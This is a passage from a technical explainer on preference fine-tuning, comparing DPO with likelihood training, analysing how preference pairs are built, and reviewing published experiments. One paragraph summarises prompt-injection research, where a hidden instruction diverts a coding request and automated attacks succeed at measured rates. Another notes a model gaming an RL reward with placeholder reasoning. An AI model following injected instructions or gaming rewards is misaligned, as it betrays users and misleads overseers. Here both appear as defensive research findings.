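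The same thing happens in larger models. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and Mistral-7B on the chosen responses from two preference datasets. On prompts outside the training set, the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both rose, and the gap between them hardly grew. DPO widened the gap for both models, though with Pythia it also lowered the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses.

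Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, suggest that influence between examples may also explain why fine-tuning strengthens certain hallucinations. For instance, a model might answer one question with phrases from the training answer to another.

### Measurements on plausible wrong answers

None of these experiments singled out near misses. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) came closer by using ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. For example, one question asks which substance is a compound, and the correct answer is table salt while the wrong options include salt water. Hamdan and Yuret trained Mistral-7B on 6,615 questions with their correct answers, then measured the likelihood of different answers to new questions. Correct answers became more likely, but the most likely wrong answer became only slightly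 less likely. Accuracy rose from 60% to 66%.

They then trained a second copy of the model by likelihood training on wrong answers. To choose an option, they subtracted each option's log-likelihood under this copy from its log-likelihood under the first. Both copies favour options with common wording, so that advantage should largely cancel. Accuracy rose sharply for all three models they tested.

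| Model | Accuracy before training | After training on correct answers | With the wrong-answer copy as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred wrong answers. Going from 64 to 128 of them added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of correct answers added less than 1 on average. So few wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge, hidden by the probability it gave to other plausible answers. The result was similar when they replaced the copy trained on correct answers with the original model.

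Near misses, which were wrong options for the same question, improved accuracy more than answers to other science questions did, and text from an unrelated test helped least. Even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, so part of the benefit does not depend on the content of the mistake. The method also differs from DPO, needs two models and is hard to use for generating text. The experiment therefore shows that near misses carry useful information, but not how much of it DPO would extract.

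*Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, by Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), compares likelihood training with DPO more directly, in models that answer questions about images. The researchers took correct answers from existing datasets and made rejected ones either by having the model answer from a distorted image or by having a language model alter details such as the colour or number of objects. On MM-Vet, a test of image understanding, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 31.7 before training. Likelihood training on the correct answers raised this to 33.3, and a version of DPO on the full pairs raised it to 36.8. During preference training, the rejected answers became steadily less probable, while the probability of the correct ones stayed roughly level.

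Likelihood training can substantially lower the probability of a wrong output that has little in common with the right one. Chen and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that a model processes. In one of their examples, the user asks for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, and the injected text asks whether dinosaurs exist. The chosen response is the function, and the rejected response answers the question about dinosaurs. In Llama-7B, likelihood training on the chosen responses lowered the average log-probability of the rejected ones to about −140. DPO lowered it to about −300 without affecting the log-probability of the chosen responses.

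A log-probability of −140 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁶¹, so neither model would write that exact text by chance. The difference matters because an attacker can search for wording that makes the unwanted response likely. In tests on two newer models, attacks found by automated search succeeded up to 27% and 45% of the time after likelihood training, compared with 1% and 8% after DPO. These success rates are better evidence than the log-probabilities, which measure one wording of the failure. In the Llama-7B experiment, DPO also started from a model that had already undergone ordinary fine-tuning, whereas likelihood training started from the base model, so the gap of 160 may not be due to the loss function alone.

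### Spreading probability and concentrating it

Likelihood training also heavily penalises a model for giving any good response a low probability, and this can result in a model that gives some probability to wrong responses. The table shows an ideal model for which 408 in digits and "four hundred and eight" in words are equally good, along with two imperfect models that a network might be able to represent.

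| Model | 408 in digits | 408 in words | 398 | KL with the ideal first | KL with the ideal second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread out | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Concentrated | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

Likelihood training minimises the divergence that takes the data distribution as its first argument. If the data come from the ideal model, this favours the spread-out model, even though that model gives the near miss 20% of the time. The concentrated model does worse because it almost never writes the answer in words. Minimising the divergence with the ideal model as the second argument favours the concentrated model instead. Tajwar and colleagues call the first kind of objective mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. Reinforcement learning is mode-seeking in exactly this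 sense. DPO minimises neither divergence, but they show that it behaves similarly to a mode-seeking objective, because the probability it takes from rejected responses goes disproportionately to the outputs that are already most probable under the model.

Tajwar and colleagues compared IPO, the squared-error variant of DPO, with two forms of likelihood training on a toy problem in which a response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the reward is known. One form imitated the best of several samples, and the other weighted each response by its reward. IPO did better than both, but the best-of-several method closed most of the gap when they added a term that lowers the probability of bad responses. IPO's advantage was largest when the best responses were improbable under the reference model. In a simpler version with a single token, imitating the best sample did better than IPO when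 the best responses were common. They suggest that likelihood training works well there because there are so few possible responses, which agrees with the classifier argument.

They next trained language models on preferences about length. When the shorter of two responses was always chosen, DPO produced much shorter text than likelihood training on the chosen responses. When the chosen response was the one closer to the average length of 203, the two methods did about equally well. DPO also gained more reward on both ordinary preference datasets, as measured by a separate reward model.

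The paper's theoretical result is narrower than these experiments. The paper proves that for any model there is some dataset on which lowering the probability of rejected responses widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses at least as much as likelihood training does. If the average dot product of the chosen and rejected gradients is also zero or negative, this method leaves chosen responses more probable and rejected ones less probable than likelihood training would. Near misses are likely to break that condition because they are so similar to the correct response.

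### How much filtering and imitation can gain

A developer who has preference pairs can still use likelihood training, by discarding the rejected responses and imitating the rest. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, work out how much this can achieve. They measure a model by its win rate, the probability that a judge prefers its response to one from the starting model. If both responses in each pair come from the starting model, and training reproduces the distribution of chosen responses perfectly, then

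win rate = 0.5 + 2 × variance of a(y), averaged over prompts

where a(y) is the chance that response y beats a random response from the starting model, and the variance is taken over the starting model's responses.

In the multiplication example, suppose that the judge always prefers 408 to a wrong answer and otherwise picks at random. Then a(408) is 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 1 = 0.8, and a is 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.3 for every wrong answer. The variance of a is 0.06, so the win rate after imitation is 0.62. Imitation raises the probability of 408 from 0.40 to 0.64, which is the chance that at least one of two samples is correct, and lowers the probability of 398 from 0.35 to 0.21. A model that always answered 408 would have a win rate of 0.8.

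Likelihood training had so little effect in the length experiment because a model trained to imitate the shorter of two samples writes text about as short as those it imitates. DPO can produce text shorter than anything in the dataset. Even with a strict ranking and many distinct responses, one round of imitating the better of two samples gives a win rate of at most two thirds.

A stricter filter removes much of this limit. Zhang and Ranganath generalise the formula to any rule for selecting responses. If a program checks the answers and keeps only the answer 408, the formula gives a win rate of 0.8, the best possible. So for arithmetic, code with tests and other tasks with automatic checks, perfectly imitating the filtered responses would be enough. But real training is imperfect, and a prompt on which the model never succeeds contributes no responses to train on.

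A lower DPO loss does not always mean a better model. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with three responses, where the best beats the middle one 90% of the time and the middle one beats the worst 60% of the time. The table compares two models that training might pass through, with losses and win rates calculated from the stated probabilities at β = 1.

| Model | Best | Middle | Worst | DPO loss | Win rate |
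|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The paper reports a loss of 0.51 and a win rate of 0.54 for model A, and a loss of 0.78 and a win rate of 0.67 for model B. These figures do not match the probabilities in the paper, but the order is the same. Model B usually gives the best response, yet its loss is higher, mainly because it has made the middle response far less probable than the worst. The earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues depended on a network that could not represent the right answer. Here the model can take any form, and the responses are fresh samples rather than a fixed dataset. The mismatch between loss and win rate disappears only if training reaches the exact optimum. A developer should choose between saved versions of a model by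 checking their outputs, not by comparing their DPO losses.

### Penalising wrong text directly

Before DPO, researchers had already tried adding a penalty for wrong text to likelihood training. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds

−log(1 − p)

for each unwanted token, where p is the token's probability. As Hong and colleagues describe it, the original purpose was to stop models repeating themselves, so the unwanted tokens were ones that had appeared recently. The penalty is 0.51 at p = 0.40 and only 0.01 at p = 0.01. Its push on log p has strength p/(1 − p), which fades as the token becomes rare. The loss that Rafailov and colleagues called "unlikelihood", and which produced meaningless text, instead minimises log π(y_l|x) with constant strength.

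ORPO, the method that Hong and colleagues developed after their pilot, similarly combines imitation with a penalty. To the likelihood loss on the chosen response it adds

λ × −log σ(log[odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)]), where odds(y) = P(y)/(1 − P(y))

P(y) is the response's average probability per token (a geometric mean), and λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 in the larger experiments. ORPO uses no reference model and no separate fine-tuning stage. Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, won 71.8% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model after ORPO, 50.6% after likelihood training followed by DPO, and 48.4% after likelihood training alone. The size of the gap between ORPO and DPO is hard to interpret, because the Llama-2 baseline with DPO produced text that could not be evaluated, which suggests that the DPO settings were poor.

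### What imitation does better

Likelihood training needs only good responses, which often already exist as textbook solutions, published translations or working code. It is also easier to optimise. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several methods and found that imitating the chosen responses improved the win rate about as much as their theory predicted. DPO did so only when β was large enough, and RLHF improved it much less than predicted, even when its reward was the judge's own preferences. They rank RLHF first, DPO second and imitation last in theory, but in the reverse order for ease of optimisation.

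Likelihood training can also teach a model a response it does not yet produce. If 408 has a probability of one in a million, the likelihood loss on it is 13.8 and can fall only if 408 becomes more probable. DPO can reduce its loss just by making 398 less probable, and the model may then move to some other wrong answer. If the pairs are sampled from the model itself, they will also hardly ever include a correct response to prefer. Practitioners usually run likelihood training before DPO, which deals with both problems because DPO then starts from a model that produces good responses at least some of the time.

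Researchers are still improving imitation without using wrong outputs. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so standard likelihood training gives great weight to tokens the model considers improbable. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cancel this effect by multiplying each token's loss by its probability, which changes one line of code. They report better results than standard likelihood training on several difficult benchmarks. A token with a probability of 0.01 then counts for a hundredth as much as in standard training, so the method is probably slower to teach a model outputs it rarely produces.

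## What the preference pairs must contain

DPO learns from any difference between the chosen response and the rejected one, so its results depend heavily on how a developer assembles the pairs. Arithmetic pairs seem easy to assemble, since the chosen response can be 408 and the rejected one 398. Longer responses also differ in length, tone, layout and author, and the loss treats all of these differences alike.

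### Good responses have to appear in the data

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem stating that a DPO training step leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response cannot occur in the dataset's comparisons.

The theorem is a little too strong if taken literally, because a response's probability can change even when its logit does not. Suppose a developer has no correct answers to 17 × 24 and trains on pairs that prefer 398 to 41. Raising the logit of 398 by 1 and lowering that of 41 by 1 increases the probability of 398 from 0.35 to 0.61 and reduces that of the correct answer, 408, from 0.40 to 0.25. With shared parameters, the probability of 408 could instead rise, but a developer can't rely on DPO to make a good response more likely if no pair contains it.

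A good response can appear in the data and still lose probability. According to a second result in the paper, DPO raises the probability of a response that wins more of its comparisons than the implicit rewards predict, and lowers the probability of one that wins fewer. At the start of training, the predicted chance of winning is one half for every comparison, so a good response that the dataset mostly compares with better ones will lose probability at first.

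If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws, the model that minimises the DPO loss has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x)]^(1/β)

Here π_w(y|x) is how often y occurs as the chosen response, and π_l(y|x) is how often it occurs as the rejected one. At β = 0.1, if a response is chosen twice as often as it is rejected, its probability is multiplied by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, before rescaling. If a response never occurs as either, the ratio is 0/0, so the data do not determine its probability.

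Pan and colleagues argue from this formula that the chosen responses matter more than the rejected ones. To test the claim, they used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then paired the responses in different ways. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model, corrected for length. GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

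| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the quality of the chosen response changed scores by 10.7 points, while the quality of the rejected response changed them by 2.9. On GSM8K, all seven datasets scored within 2.2 points of each other, so the evidence that the chosen response matters more is much clearer for chat than for maths. The experiment also provides little evidence about near misses, because a "high" response is one of good overall quality and may look nothing like the best one.

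### Where the responses come from

Lowering the probability of a rejected response changes a model's behaviour most if the model often writes that response. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits tend to be off by an even number, so 428 is probably a more useful rejected answer for it than 398. A dataset of another model's responses contains that model's mistakes, so many developers sample responses from the model they are training, which are called on-policy responses.

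Huang and Goyal (2025) compared several sources of preference pairs for the same 60,000 prompts in *DCRM*. A reward model chose the better response for every source except the last, where the researchers always preferred the answer from Gemma, the stronger of two outside models. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Source of the two responses | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
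|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Both from the model itself | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Both from Gemma-2-9B | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Both from Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| The same, with Gemma always chosen | 13.3 | 10.3 |

On-policy pairs were clearly best for the older model, but pairs written by Gemma did slightly better for the newer one. Pairs in which one model wrote both responses beat mixed pairs in nearly every case. Selection may explain part of that advantage, because the single-model pairs were the best and worst of five samples, while the mixed pairs had only one sample from each model.

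A small share of on-policy data can be enough to improve results. When Pan and colleagues mixed 10% of it into a dataset with good chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and the GSM8K score from 80.8 to 82.2, although the score on a truthfulness test fell by about two points. Doubling the share to 20% brought no further gain. When the chosen responses were poor, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only about two points.

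On-policy responses need a filter before they can serve as rejected ones. If a developer fixes the chosen responses and rejects whatever the current model writes, DPO turns into something close to likelihood training. The push on the rejected side is the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the model's own samples, and that average is zero:

sum over y of π(y|x) × ∇ log π(y|x) = sum over y of ∇ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

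At small β, the weight σ(−margin) stays near one half for every pair, so DPO mostly trains the model towards the chosen response and penalises it for moving away from the reference model. Pan and colleagues confirmed this in training on UltraFeedback, where this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 79.7 on GSM8K, compared with 35.8 and 79.5 for likelihood training on the same chosen responses.

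The pushes no longer cancel if the developer rejects only wrong samples. Their average is then the gradient of log P(wrong), where P(wrong) is the total probability of all wrong answers, and moving against this gradient lowers that total. A rejected response therefore adds something beyond imitation only if somebody has checked that it is worse than the preferred one.

#### How sampling changes the optimum

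If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the language model can represent any distribution, the best solution for DPO does not depend on which pairs the developer samples. Real preferences may not be so regular. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study the consequences mainly for IPO, the variant with a squared error, whose optimum is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(s(y)/β)

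where s(y) is the chance that y beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution.

Suppose response A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A wins every match-up, so it should rank first. But if the developer samples the three equally often, s is 0.53 for A and 0.63 for B, because B beats C so often. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, B ends up 2.7 times as probable as A. If C makes up only 10% of the samples and A and B 45% each, A becomes slightly more probable than B.

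Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution puts such an overall winner first for every set of preferences, although for any given set with a winner, some distribution does. This problem does not arise in arithmetic. If 408 always beats a wrong answer and wrong answers tie with each other, s is exactly 0.5 higher for 408 than for any wrong answer, whichever answers the developer samples.

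Many developers repeat the process, sampling new pairs from each trained model and sometimes making that model the next reference. The paper shows that such loops can concentrate nearly all the probability on one top response. If preferences are circular, the probabilities can instead oscillate without settling. Concentration would be welcome when the answer is 408, but not when it makes a model tell the same story every time. Keeping the original reference model, penalising departures from it more strongly and using fewer on-policy samples reduce the risk. The evidence comes from proofs and from simulations based on real human ratings, with four responses per prompt, so it does not establish how quickly a full language model would behave this way.

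### A difference in quality

The chosen response can be worse than what the model in training already writes. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference in quality between two responses can improve a model even when it already writes better than either.

In one experiment, researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response from models at or above roughly the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then used the remaining pairs to train the stronger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before this training, the model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks. Likelihood training on the chosen responses lowered the average to 56.1, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

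A second experiment made the mechanism easier to see by counting bold section headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 per response, more than any response in the DPO data contained.

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Likelihood training on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
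| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards using three headings, while DPO kept increasing the number until nearly every word was a heading. DPO can therefore raise the probability of responses that no pair contains, but the pairs favoured more headings without setting a limit. Going beyond the examples in this way is harmless when the preference is for correctness, but may not be when it is for headings, politeness or caution.

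Geng and colleagues also tested the idea on Tülu 3, a full, open post-training recipe that starts from the Tülu-3-8B-SFT model. Its original preference data takes the chosen responses largely from much bigger models and uses GPT-4o as the judge, at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers replaced this data with pairs in which the chosen response always came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

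Across 21 such pairings of Qwen models, gains grew with the gap in quality until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings with small gaps between very strong models made the trained model worse, and the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training.

To explain why weak pairs can work, the paper analyses a simple classifier, the student, that learns from two flawed teachers. Training towards the better teacher and away from the worse one moves the student along the difference between them. Errors that both teachers share cancel out, and with many dimensions the remaining errors are mostly unrelated to the student's own. The student improves with high probability, provided training stops before the student learns those remaining errors.

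This seems to conflict with the finding that the chosen response matters most, especially as both groups trained the same Tülu model. Much of the conflict may come from the different tests they used. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response had a strong effect on AlpacaEval 2 and hardly any on maths, while Geng and colleagues averaged over many tests of knowledge and reasoning. Geng and colleagues also found that the chosen response's quality did matter up to roughly the level of the model being trained.

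### How much correctness labels contribute

For maths problems, developers usually label one solution in a pair as better based on its final answer. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much this label contributes. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on written solutions to maths problems.

DPO on weak pairs also improved Nemotron. In each pair, the preferred solution came from s1-7B, a weaker reasoning model, and the other from s1-3B, and nobody had checked the answers. The improvement was about as large as with DPO on pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 with checked answers. Likelihood training on the same s1-7B solutions made Nemotron worse.

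The researchers then had Nemotron-4B write solutions to 3,500 problems and built four datasets, one for each combination of correct and incorrect solutions as the preferred and rejected responses. The base model scored about 71.1% on the maths benchmarks. Training on any of the four datasets, even the one that preferred incorrect solutions to correct ones, raised the score to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones worked best, and preferring one incorrect solution to another worked worst.

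Training on any of the datasets raised the model's score by at least 0.8 points, even when the correctness labels were reversed. If the model learned mostly from these labels, reversing them should have made it worse than it was at the start. The best dataset gained 1.9 points, so the labels can explain at most 1.1 of them. Each dataset has only one score, so even that 1.1-point difference may be partly noise.

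Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. The four datasets alone do not establish this. Incorrect solutions probably contain worse reasoning on average, so reversing the labels should have reversed that signal too. Something common to all four datasets, such as the length or style of Nemotron-4B's solutions, may instead have produced the shared gain. A run with random labels would help distinguish between these explanations.

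A different experiment provides better evidence for the role of reasoning. A judge model scored each solution on qualities such as whether each step follows from the one before. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in a given quality did about as well as training on all 16,500, and step-to-step coherence was the most consistently useful quality to select by.

The result also depends on the solutions being long, where the final answer is a tiny part of the text and a wrong answer can follow pages of sound work. If the two responses are just "408" and "398", they differ only in correctness. To steer a model away from a particular error in a long solution, a developer needs a pair in which that error accounts for most of the difference.

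### Few irrelevant differences

Huang and Goyal turn this requirement into a number, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

DCRM = [σ(r_w − r_l) − 0.5] / (e + p + 1)

The numerator measures the useful difference, where r_w and r_l are the scores a separate reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses. The denominator measures the total difference, where e is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other, and p is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model.

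Suppose the reward is 1 for 408 and 0 for any wrong answer, and each digit is a token. Both 398 and 41 are two edits away from 408, but the reference model gives 398 a probability much closer to that of 408.

| Pair | Numerator | e | p | DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 preferred to 398 | 0.231 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.074 |
| 408 preferred to 41 | 0.231 | 2 | 2.08 | 0.045 |

The near miss has the higher DCRM. Across datasets, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. Since this correlation could have other causes, the researchers also used DCRM to choose pairs. From five responses per prompt, they took the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the one with the largest reward difference. For Llama-3.2-1B's own responses, this raised the AlpacaEval score from 22.8 to 24.8, but for Llama-2-7B it made almost no difference.

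Two similar responses make a useful pair only when the small difference between them is the one the model should learn. An ablation tested the formula by removing one part at a time. Without the reward term, the method picks the two most similar responses, and Llama-2's score fell from 22.4 to 14.8, not far above the 12.6 it had before training.

#### Revising an answer instead of replacing it

A developer can also create close pairs by editing responses. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve each answer while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. They call this method CLAIR, for contrastive learning from AI revisions. In one example, the original says that two of the five restaurants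 in a table are in Paris, and the revision corrects this to three.

GPT-4 Turbo is stronger than Llama, so good results might come simply from its better writing. As a control, the researchers had it answer the same prompts from scratch and marked those answers as preferred over Llama's. The table gives the best change in score across 18 saved checkpoints on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

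| Pairs | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | Imitation, June version | Imitation, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers from Llama, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | +4.00 | +5.20 | +0.65 | +4.20 |
| Two answers from other models, already ranked | +1.10 | +4.30 | −1.95 | +2.85 |
| Llama's answer and its revision (CLAIR) | +0.55 | +5.05 | +0.65 | +2.70 |
| Llama's answer and a new one from GPT-4 Turbo | −5.00 | −3.10 | +2.45 | +5.05 |

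The last row shows that imitating GPT-4 Turbo's new answers helped, but using them as the chosen side of DPO pairs made the model worse at every checkpoint. Using revisions as the chosen side avoided this damage. An independent answer differs from Llama's in many ways, and DPO can reduce its loss by learning any of them.

With ordinary DPO, CLAIR's revisions gave no better results than two ranked samples from Llama itself. CLAIR's best-known result, an improvement of 7.65 points on the June version, required a different loss, APO-zero, which separately rewards raising the likelihood of the chosen response and lowering that of the rejected one. The revisions were also not very minimal. They differed from the originals by 1,108 characters on average, only slightly less than the 1,258 between two samples from Llama.

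### When length or style differs instead

Two projects from 2026 show how an irrelevant difference between chosen and rejected responses can dominate training. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) wanted a model to answer questions about documents it had studied in earlier training. They used the reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one, assuming the latter would contain errors to remove. But the model already knew much of the material. In their reading-comprehension data, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in length and wording.

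With the original paper's learning rate, DPO lowered accuracy from 56.2% to at most 52.8%, because training against a style also made correct answers in that style less likely. Gentler settings only brought accuracy back to about the starting level. Removing the pairs without a factual error helped little, because the two answers in each remaining pair still differed in style.

The remedy was to reverse the style-only pairs. In 300 pairs, for example, 100 might contain a real error and 200 differ only in style. Training on the 100 in the normal direction also pushes the model towards the reference style. Reversing the other 200, each at half weight, pushes it away from that style by the same total amount, so the style effects cancel and the effect of the factual difference remains. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is similar in every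 pair. Accuracy rose to 59.2%, and the best checkpoints of three runs averaged 58.6%. Correcting for length alone gave 57.3%.

On a second task, which asked about facts that had changed over time, 85% of the pairs differed only in style. Accuracy was 0.885 before preference training, 0.738 after DPO and 0.982 with the reversed pairs.

In the other project, the developers introduced the unwanted difference themselves. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese. After supervised fine-tuning, the smaller model skipped its reasoning in 64.5% of responses. To fix this, the developers sampled four responses to each prompt, scored them with a judge model and other measures, and built DPO pairs from the results. They also required the chosen response's final answer to be longer than the rejected one's.

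DPO restored the reasoning, and the smaller model's benchmark average rose from 49.0 to 59.2. But models were supposed to reply with only the letter of the correct option, and the share of answers that did so fell from 99% to 70% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 10% after DPO. In a test on Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.3 to 77.4 because many of its answers no longer began with an option letter. The preferred answer in every pair was the longer one, and none was preferred for following the instruction.

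Before training, a developer can look for these problems by comparing the average length and the format of the chosen and rejected responses, and by checking a sample of the rejected responses for actual errors.

### Labels that are right often enough

The preference pairs can include some wrong labels without much harm. In the weak-pair experiments, Geng and colleagues labelled the larger model's answer as better without reading it, and GPT-4o agreed with only 80.5% of those labels. If a fifth of the labels on a certain kind of pair are wrong at random, the best-fitting margin is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which is smaller than with clean labels but still has the right sign.

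Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the person or model labelling the pairs also makes the carrying error, the labels will consistently favour 398 over 408, and DPO will teach the model the wrong answer. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied this situation by having small models supervise larger ones in maths, database code and safe instruction-following. The small models supplied both the example answers for likelihood training and the preference labels.

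Likelihood training worked fairly well despite the unreliable labels, and the larger models became more accurate than their supervisors. Several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the models worse. DPO did work on the maths problems when the researchers replaced the small model's labels with ones based on the known answers. With unreliable labels, a small β let the model fit the labelling errors, and a large β kept it from changing enough to undo what it had learned from bad examples.

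Ye and colleagues used the same kind of labels to improve the training data, in a method called iterative label refinement. The supervisor compares each training example with a new answer from the model, and the new answer replaces the example if the supervisor prefers it. Likelihood training then starts again on the updated examples. The method beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size tested, and in a study where people labelled responses under time pressure. One likely advantage is that a wrong label adds at most one poor example to the dataset.

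The comparison applies to tasks that are hard to judge. For arithmetic or code with good tests, a program can label answers almost perfectly, but that also makes another method possible.

### Fixed pairs or a checker

A program that can label pairs can also score new responses during training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does this by sampling several responses to a prompt, checking each one and raising the probability of those that score above the group's average.

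Its main advantage is that the training data change as the model changes. If DPO on a fixed dataset lowers the probability of 398, some of that probability may move to 428, which appears in no pair. A checker marks 428 as wrong as soon as the model writes it. The developer also doesn't have to find a rejected response that resembles the chosen one, because the model's own current mistakes serve as the rejected responses.

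The Cantonese project used DPO and then reinforcement learning. For the larger model, the benchmark average was 74.4 before supervised fine-tuning, 61.9 after it, 64.2 after DPO and 73.2 after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning reward combined answer correctness with checks on format, language and script, so it covered requirements that the DPO pairs had left out. The reward had its own loopholes, and the developers had to give zero to responses whose reasoning was only a placeholder such as "none".

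These figures measure what reinforcement learning added after DPO, not how the two methods compare directly. Reinforcement learning started from the DPO model, used different prompts, and took 1,256 GPU-hours for the larger model, compared with 115 for DPO. Some of the improvement may also come from formatting, since the benchmark's software had failed to read many of the DPO model's answers.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute than training on fixed pairs, and it also needs the model to succeed occasionally. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 samples has only a 15% chance of containing a correct answer, and a group whose responses all get the same score provides no training signal. A DPO pair can take its correct answer from a textbook or a stronger model. Most translation and open-ended writing tasks have no checker, so reinforcement learning needs a reward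 model for them, and fixed pairs are simpler.

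## Building near-miss pairs, and what they have achieved

The argument for near misses is that a model can often avoid an absurd answer by following a crude rule. A near miss satisfies the same rule as the correct answer, so the model can tell them apart only by learning the distinction that matters.

In the earlier example of 17 × 24, with 408 chosen and 41 rejected, the model might learn only that the answer has three digits, cutting the probability of 41 from 0.05 to 0.0005. If all the other answers have three digits, they share the freed probability in proportion to their existing probabilities, so 408 rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and 398 from 0.35 to 0.37. At β = 0.1, the loss on this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.487, although the model is hardly better at multiplying.

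With 398 as the rejected answer, the same rule raises both log-probabilities by the same amount, so the margin stays at zero and the pair keeps its full starting weight. Checking the last digit doesn't help either, since both answers end in 8. Eliminating 398 and sharing out its probability in the same way would also bring a larger gain, raising the probability of 408 to 0.62.

This argument needs testing, because in chat Pan and colleagues got slightly better results from the worst rejected responses than from good ones. A proper test keeps the chosen responses, the loss and the amount of training fixed, and changes only how hard the rejected responses are, but few experiments do this. Comparisons with the model before DPO, or with likelihood training, also include any gain DPO would have made with easier wrong answers.

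### Good translations with small flaws

One way to get near misses is to collect several good outputs and reject the least good. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) did this for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter model already trained by likelihood on human translations. More training of that kind could improve the model little, because the human translations were often worse than its own. For translation into English, ALMA's version scored higher than the human one for 73% of sentences on one automatic metric and 60% on another. For example, one human translator had rendered a Chinese sentence as "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", without explaining that the CEP is Haiti's electoral council.

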